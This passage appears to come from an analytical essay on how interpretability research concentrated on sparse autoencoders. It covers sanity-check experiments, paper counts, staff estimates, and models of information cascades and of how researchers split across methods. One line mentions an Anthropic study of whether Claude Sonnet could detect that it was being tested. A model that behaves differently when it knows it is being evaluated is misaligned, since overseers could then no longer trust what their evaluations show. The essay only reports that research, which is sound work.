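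*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommended "method minimalism", which means starting with the simplest tools, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something more complicated only when these fail. Researchers who follow this rule will rarely start by training an SAE.

In a talk at about the same time, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported the change with an example from Anthropic. Researchers there had studied whether Claude Sonnet could detect when it was being tested, and simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. That September, Wiblin had introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was "probably dead". The phrase was Wiblin's summary, but it fits the December statement. Since March, the team's doubts had grown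 from one method to the aim of fully understanding a model. This broader doubt was closer to the lesson that Marks had drawn from the probing results.

Judging interpretability by its usefulness has critics too. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum discussion, argues that interpretability research has overhead that simpler methods don't, yet has to beat those methods on their own terms. On this view, the projects that survive will be the ones that scored well, whether or not anybody understands the model better. This would be a serious problem if every laboratory adopted the same standard. But the opposite standard prevailed in 2024, when SAE researchers measured their progress almost entirely by tests from within interpretability, and the weaknesses took more than a year to become clear.

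Anthropic continued with methods closely related to SAEs. Its large 2025 study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used transcoders to trace circuits. The researchers examined, for example, which concepts a model represents when it adds numbers or has just written the first line of a poem. They kept track of what their method failed to reconstruct, as Marks and colleagues had done with their error nodes. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

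The two best-known teams in the field both made SAEs a priority in early 2024. By the end of 2025, one was still building on the method, while the other advised people to try almost everything else first. These stated priorities don't show how many researchers switched topics.

### Tests against random directions

People who stayed with SAEs also faced the problem that the usual measures of quality might not mean much. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues had described a hypothetical SAE in which nearly every latent responds to one particular pair of words, while a few incomprehensible latents handle everything else. The average latent would be easy to describe, so the SAE would get an excellent score for interpretability, but its explanation of almost any sentence would be useless. They recommended giving more weight to the latents that are active most often. Heap and colleagues had raised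 a similar worry in 2025, when they found that the standard way of training SAEs and describing their latents seemed to work about as well on language models with random weights as on trained ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested the measures in two ways. They first used artificial data, so that they knew which directions an SAE should find. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. Then they trained SAEs of four designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so an ideal SAE could have matched every direction.

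When all the directions were equally common, the BatchTopK SAE accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data but found only three of the 3,200 directions. An SAE can do this because, with so many directions in such a small space, many different combinations of 20 directions come close to the same point. Two of the other designs did about as badly, but the original TopK design recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as features in real text are, TopK found 43% and the other three found between 7% and 9%, mainly the most common ones.

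The researchers then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B, but kept part of each SAE random. In one version, the decoder directions never changed from their random starting values. In another, the encoder's patterns were fixed, so chance largely determined which text activated each latent. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move only within a limited angle of where they began. If the standard measures detect real learning, these SAEs should score far below normal ones.

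Many of the frozen SAEs' scores were close to those of normal SAEs. Automatically written descriptions predicted the activity of soft-frozen latents with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for normal ones. Soft-frozen SAEs did about as well as normal SAEs on a test of whether a single fact, such as the country Paris is in, can be edited without changing related facts. An SAE with completely fixed decoder directions and a normal SAE both scored 0.70 at one level of sparsity on a test of how well a single latent can identify a concept.

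Some of these results are less damaging than they sound. The soft-frozen directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which allowed them to turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that turns that far can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a great deal. When only the decoder is fixed, the encoder can still learn which text should activate each latent, and the single-latent test depends on the encoder alone.

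The stricter versions did worse on other measures. A normal JumpReLU SAE accounted for 85% of the variation in the activations and a soft-frozen one for 79%, but versions with a fully fixed decoder or encoder accounted for only 58% and 60%, respectively. On the fact-editing test, these fully fixed versions scored about 0.6, while normal SAEs scored over 0.7. Normal SAEs had evidently learned something that random directions don't provide. But a high score doesn't prove that an SAE has found a model's real features, because an SAE with a largely random dictionary can get a fairly high score too. Korznikov and colleagues presented their work as a criticism of the tests, not "a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suggested that anyone proposing a new design should first check that it clearly beats the partly random versions.

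## How large the concentration was, and whether it was herding

In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers wrote that the field had put too much into SAEs, but they gave no figure, and nobody seems to have published a reliable one since. The available paper counts and guesses about staff disagree widely, mostly because they cover different groups of people.

### Counting papers

ICML (2024) hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in Vienna that July and accepted 93 papers. The best measure of concentration would be the share of those papers that train, change, test or rely on SAEs, the same rule as for the MATS lists. At least four do, or 4%, but the true share could be several times higher. Karvonen and colleagues' study of board-game models won an honourable mention. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) compared SAE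 designs on the Mary-and-John task. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane et al., 2024) trained SAEs on what attention layers add to the residual stream, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied SAEs to an image classifier.

The prizes are weak evidence that SAEs did not dominate the workshop. Only one of the five winning papers was about dictionary learning. The others covered the geometry of concepts, a way to read information from activations, statistical tests of circuits, and problems with counterfactual explanations. Submissions closed on 29 May, about a week after Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet, so most of the papers must reflect choices researchers made before the large laboratory runs.

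At a NeurIPS workshop in December 2024, three of the 33 listed posters (9%) had "sparse autoencoders" or "SAEs" in the title. Six titles mentioned steering, including two of those three. This count is rough because it misses papers that use SAEs without naming them in the title, and because the workshop was broader than mechanistic interpretability, with posters on image generation and on answering questions from retrieved documents. NEMI (2024), a New England meeting on mechanistic interpretability, had four titled talks in its morning session, none with SAEs in the title.

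By contrast, nearly two-thirds of the interpretability papers from the summer 2024 MATS cohort were about SAEs or transcoders. Comparing that share with the 9% for NeurIPS posters exaggerates the difference, because many of the posters weren't about interpretability. Of all 35 MATS papers, 31% were about SAEs or transcoders. Even so, the concentration seems to have been much stronger among safety researchers with links to the large laboratories than among academics who study the insides of models.

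*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 SAE studies: one from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026. It has no comparable count of other interpretability research, so it can't show what share of the field SAEs had.

The researchers warn that their chart is also "not a publication-growth curve", since it uses the year of whichever version of a paper they selected. For instance, they date OpenAI's paper on TopK SAEs and Marks and colleagues' paper on circuits to 2025, although both appeared in the first half of 2024. Some of the apparent jump in 2025 therefore comes from the delay between a preprint and a conference. But the 2026 figure does show that SAE research was still plentiful more than a year after Google DeepMind made it a lower priority.

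### Estimating staff

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) is an annual list of research agendas that includes a guess at how many people work on each. The guesses are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on SAEs count as one.

| Entry in the 2024 edition | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering models (a catch-all) | 100+ |
| Sparse autoencoders | 10–50 |
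| Concept-based interpretability | 10–100 |
| Toy models of learning | 10–50 |
| How structure develops in training (Timaeus) | 10+? |
| EleutherAI's interpretability work | 6 |
| Causal abstraction | 1–10 |
| Computational mechanics (Simplex) | 1–10 |
| A startup's general-purpose interpretability tools | 1–10 |

The catch-all category is the closest of these to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. If it includes everyone who worked on SAEs, they made up at most half of the people in it. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had informally estimated that there were 50 positions in mechanistic interpretability. On that estimate, SAE work could have occupied anywhere from a fifth of the field to all of it.

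Even without the catch-all, SAEs could account for anywhere from 5% of the remaining total, if the SAE figure is at the bottom of its range and the others are at the top, to 56% in the opposite case. Some people also appear under more than one entry. The reviewers say they specialize in almost none of the subjects, used only public information and spent about an hour on each entry.

In the next edition, Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* raised the estimate to 50 to 100 FTEs for 2025, the year the best-known negative results appeared. Taken literally, the two ranges allow anything from no change to a tenfold increase. The category had also widened to include Anthropic's circuit tracing and some ways of decomposing activations without an SAE.

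The people listed changed more clearly than the numbers did. The 2024 entry named ten people and the 2025 entry named nine, but only Leo Gao of OpenAI is in both. Three of the others from 2024, Neel Nanda, Lee Sharkey and Samuel Marks, appear instead in Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025). These lists are only a loose guide to who worked on what, since the pragmatic one also names Dario Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers, and Sharkey was mainly working on splitting up weights. Nanda is also an author of 12 of the 43 papers listed under sparse coding for 2025. At least three of the 43 came out of the summer 2024 MATS cohort, so the list partly reflects decisions people had made a year earlier.

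No reliable figure exists for the share of mechanistic interpretability work that went to SAEs in 2024. SAEs were probably the most popular single method among safety-focused researchers, and they made up most interpretability projects in some programs, such as MATS. The evidence doesn't support the claim that most of the wider field worked on them.

### An information cascade

Even an exact share would not show why people chose SAEs. Two models from outside the field help separate the possible reasons. No published study seems to have applied either to SAEs, and the numbers used here are invented to show how the models work.

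Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a theory of information cascades in 1992. In a cascade, people set aside their own evidence because other people's choices seem to outweigh it. They can see what others chose but not the evidence behind those choices.

Suppose one of two research methods is better, but nobody knows which. Researchers commit to a method one after another, each after running a private trial that points to the better method 70% of the time. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

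Ana chooses first. She has only her own trial to go on, so she picks the worse method with probability 0.3. Ben sees her choice and can infer what her trial showed. If his own trial agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two trials cancel out and he tosses a coin. When Ana is wrong, Ben is therefore wrong too with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

and the probability that both choose the worse method is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195.

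Chloe now sees two people using the same method. Ana's choice multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Ben's choice is weaker evidence because he may have tossed a coin, so it multiplies the odds by only 0.85/0.65, or 1.31. If Chloe's own trial favours the other method, it multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, which cancels the effect of Ana's choice. The odds are still 1.31 to 1 in favour of the popular method, so Chloe adopts it whatever her trial showed. Everyone after her is in the same position, so their choices add no new information, however many people join.

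Ana and Ben both choose the better method with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, their trials cancel out, and the next two people start afresh. The probability that a cascade eventually settles on the worse method is therefore

0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.25

If 25 researchers had published their trials and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than 2% of the time.

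Cascades are also fragile. If someone publishes one more trial, no better than the others, that favours the unpopular method, the public odds for the popular method drop from about 3:1 to 1.31:1. The next researcher's own trial is then enough to determine which method they choose. In a field that is in a pure cascade, researchers should start to leave the popular method after a single credible negative result.

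### How to divide researchers between two routes

A cascade can lead many people to make the same mistake. Concentration can also harm research when everyone is right about which method is best. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community may do better if some of its members work on the less promising approach.

Suppose that 50 researchers can work on either of two routes, and that at most one of the routes can succeed. With n people on it, each route has the following chance of success:

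better route: 0.6 (1 − e^(−n/10))

other route: 0.3 (1 − e^(−n/10))

Each extra person on a route adds less to the chance of success than the one before. If all 50 choose the better route, the last to join raises the chance by about 0.0004. That person would raise it by 0.029, almost 70 times as much, by moving to the empty route.

| On the better route | On the other route | Chance that one succeeds |
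|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 36 | 14 | 0.81 |
| 28 | 22 | 0.83 |

Researchers who each wanted as much credit as possible would split 36/14 if the people on a successful route shared the credit equally. Each of the 36 on the better route would expect 0.584/36, or about 0.0162, and each of the 14 on the other route would expect 0.226/14, or about 0.0161, so nobody would gain by switching. The best split for the community is about 28/22, but self-interest brings researchers most of the way to it because a crowded route offers each person less credit.

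In this example, 72% of researchers can use one method with very little reduction in the community's chance of success. The chance drops substantially only when nobody works on the alternative. The same is true if the researchers are wrong about the better route and the parameter that determines its chance of success is also 0.3 instead of 0.6. Staying at 36/14 then gives a chance of 0.52, compared with 0.55 for an even split and 0.30 for putting everyone on one route.

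SAEs and their alternatives weren't mutually exclusive, which weakens the case for spreading out. If the two routes in the original example can succeed or fail independently, putting everyone on the better one gives a 0.60 chance of success. A 36/14 split gives 0.68, and no other split improves on that by as much as half a percentage point. Circuit analysis, causal abstraction, steering and research on training all continued in 2024, so mechanistic interpretability was never close to having everyone on one route. The model can't show whether the actual balance was right, because nobody knows the real chances of success.

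### Could researchers see one another's evidence?

In a pure cascade, people can see what others chose but not the evidence behind the choice, but the large laboratories published a lot of their evidence. Anthropic shared small training runs in its monthly updates. In April 2024, Google DeepMind released SAE results that had not met its own bar for a full paper, including the mixed results on steering.

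Some researchers who took up SAEs also had their own evidence. Google DeepMind's team had failed to explain factual recall neuron by neuron. Gorton tested SAEs on InceptionV1, where researchers had already mapped the curve detectors by hand and knew of gaps in the set. The SAEs found curve detectors that filled some of those gaps. This was modest evidence that the method worked, and it didn't depend on what anyone else was working on. Kissane et al. used SAEs to study why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same job. The SAE latents suggested that some heads respond to long repeated sequences and others to short ones, and a more rigorous analysis supported the idea.

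The organisers of the ICML workshop, who included Nanda, also pointed to results. Their call for papers said they were particularly excited about work that built on "recent successes using dictionary learning", and cited Bricken and colleagues and Marks and colleagues. But stated reasons are weak evidence of motives, because researchers are expected to justify a method by its results, and hardly anyone would write that they chose SAEs because Anthropic had. An invitation from prominent researchers also encourages submissions on the subject, whatever the organisers' reasons were.

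The evidence that stayed private was mostly disappointing. Sharkey's group, for example, was noticing conceptual problems while the wider community was still excited. As late as February 2025, few negative results on practical tasks had been published. If a researcher found an SAE no better than a probe and didn't publish the result, other people saw only the successes. This is a milder version of the situation Bikhchandani and his co-authors described.

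Public evidence doesn't make a field safe from shared mistakes. Suppose everyone relies on the same paper, which has a 70% chance of being right, and nobody runs a further test. There is then a 30% chance that they are all wrong, slightly higher than in the cascade. Many of the people who started on SAEs in early 2024 were relying on the same two papers from the previous autumn. Each of them may have read the papers carefully and drawn a sensible conclusion, but their judgements weren't independent, so the size of the group wasn't good evidence that SAEs worked.

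### Baselines that researchers did and didn't run

People who choose a method on its merits should want to know whether it beats the alternatives, and some researchers were asking for that comparison in 2024. The same ICML call asked where mechanistic interpretability provides value when compared fairly with linear probes or fine-tuning, and whether it could win a "fair fight" against strong methods such as representation engineering. It also invited rigorous negative results. Casper made a similar demand that month, so at least some of the field's leading researchers agreed with its critics about what was missing.

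Makelov ran one such comparison in time for the workshop. He steered a model on the Mary-and-John task with latents from several kinds of SAE, and compared the latents with features learned under supervision. With a simple rule for choosing good SAEs, the latents did about as well as the supervised features, and much better than in earlier work. TopK and Gated SAEs generally did better than the other designs. This gave researchers in July 2024 a reason to continue with SAEs. However, the task had no practical use and researchers had already analyzed it in great detail, so the result didn't show that SAEs would help with problems outside interpretability.

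Judging by their titles, two of the three SAE posters at the NeurIPS workshop were tests of the method. One was about whether SAEs can decompose steering vectors, and the other was about what SAEs can and cannot do on formal languages, which are artificial languages with known rules. So researchers were testing SAEs by the end of the year, but they seldom compared them with the best ordinary method for a practical task.

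Later comparisons show how much the choice of baseline matters. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark on controlling the language in which a model answers, where difference in means scored 84.5 on the model's activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. They note that the two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. They also found that some classification results favouring SAEs came from comparisons with probes that read only the last token.

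The lack of comparisons with strong baselines is the best evidence that researchers were more enthusiastic about SAEs than their knowledge justified. It doesn't prove herding, because a group that judged SAEs independently could also have put the basic science first. But comparing SAEs with linear probes takes little compute, and hundreds of SAEs were free to download from August 2024, so scarce resources can't explain why so few people made the comparison.

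### Duplicated designs

If too many people work on one method, some of them will duplicate each other's work. The clearest case is BatchTopK and Mutual Choice, two nearly identical ways to relax TopK's fixed number of active latents. Both came out of the same MATS cohort.

Lamsiyah and colleagues list two later designs that also let the number of active latents vary between inputs. Top-AFA sets the number for each input with a formula based on how close the latents' directions are to perpendicular. AdaptiveK trains a predictor of the input's complexity and uses more latents for more complex inputs. JumpReLU SAEs had allowed the number to vary since July 2024, so researchers had at least five designs that addressed much the same complaint. BatchTopK's advantage over JumpReLU is doubtful, since comparisons of how well the two preserved Gemma 2 2B's predictions gave mixed results.

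Matryoshka SAEs are a less clear case. They require small groups of latents to reconstruct the activations without the rest. For example, the first 2,000 latents might have to do it alone, then the first 8,000, then all 32,000. The small group has too few latents to represent every detail separately, so it tends to learn general properties, and the later latents add finer ones. This reduces absorption. Other researchers have built hierarchies by switching on specific "child" latents only when a general "parent" is active, or by training another SAE on the directions the first one learned. These designs share an aim but make different assumptions, and comparing them could be informative.

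Bart Bussmann is the first author of both the BatchTopK and Matryoshka papers, and Nanda is an author of both. The two designs came from overlapping teams and fixed different faults, so they don't duplicate each other. The Matryoshka paper's other authors are Noa Nabeshima and Adam Karvonen, but an author list can't show whether any of the four had started on the idea separately.

Duplication is weaker evidence of herding than it looks, because several capable people could have noticed the obvious flaw in OpenAI's popular published design without copying one another. Trying several fixes can also be useful, because an SAE that does well in one setting may fail in another. In one experiment on artificial data with 128 known directions, TopK recovered 98.4% of them when 20 latents were active and only 23.4% when 50 were. But the duplication does show falling returns. The second person to fix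 a flaw adds much less than the first, like the last researcher on the crowded route in Kitcher's model, and the same effort might have gone into the missing baselines.

### Shared tools and the job market

People may also choose the same method because it is easy to start using. The ICML organisers wrote that introductory materials, coding tutorials and easy-to-use software had contributed significantly to the rapid growth of mechanistic interpretability as a whole. By late 2024, newcomers to SAEs also had Neuronpedia, SAE Lens and Gemma Scope.

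The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues fits this explanation. At least 64 of its 138 studies used or compared existing dictionaries instead of mainly building new ones. Dictionary design was the main topic of five of the 18 studies from 2024 (28%), but only ten of the 66 from 2026 (15%). The number of studies of speech, images and other media rose from one in the first three years to 11 in 2026. The reviewers chose their studies for a survey of language processing, so these percentages may not hold for SAE research in general. They do suggest that many later researchers treated SAEs as an available tool and applied them to their own subjects.

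Choosing a method because it is convenient isn't herding in the strict sense, since a researcher would make the same choice if nobody else used the tools. But the tools exist partly because earlier researchers chose the method, so one group's enthusiasm can make the method easier for the next group to use. This can keep a method popular after the original reasons for choosing it have weakened.

The job market mattered most for people at the start of their careers. Anthropic was hiring for SAE work in early 2024, and MATS scholars tended to work on their mentors' subjects. Ten students who follow one mentor add labour to the field but no independent judgement, so if herding happened anywhere in 2024, it was probably among these early-career researchers. Following a mentor was still fairly reasonable, since a student with little evidence of their own would usually have done worse by picking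 a method at random than by trusting someone who had trained dozens of SAEs.

### How fast effort responded to bad news

The field was slow to look for evidence against sparse autoencoders, but its leaders reacted quickly once they had it. More than a year passed between the two papers of autumn 2023 and the first broad comparisons with simpler methods, in early 2025. Google DeepMind's team then changed its priorities within about two months. Its researchers could list the results that had changed their minds, including several of their own, which would have been harder for people who had only been following a fashion.

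Elsewhere the response was much slower. Shallow Review's estimate for sparse coding was at least as high in 2025 as in 2024, and SAE studies continued to appear in 2026. A pure cascade should have ended sooner. Publication delays explain part of the lag, since a paper from late 2025 may describe a project that began before the negative results. Researchers who had learned the tools or promised SAE work in a grant proposal also had practical reasons to finish their projects.

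Others continued because, like Marks or Peng and colleagues, they read the evidence differently. Some of the continuing work responded to the bad news. Judging by their titles, at least nine of the 43 papers in Shallow Review's 2025 list test SAEs, compare them with something else or describe their faults.

Imitation of the best-known teams is a poor explanation for projects that began after March 2025, because Google DeepMind and the main MATS mentors were turning to other subjects by then. Anthropic still used closely related methods, so newcomers had one prominent example to follow, but they could no longer assume that all the experts had made the same choice.
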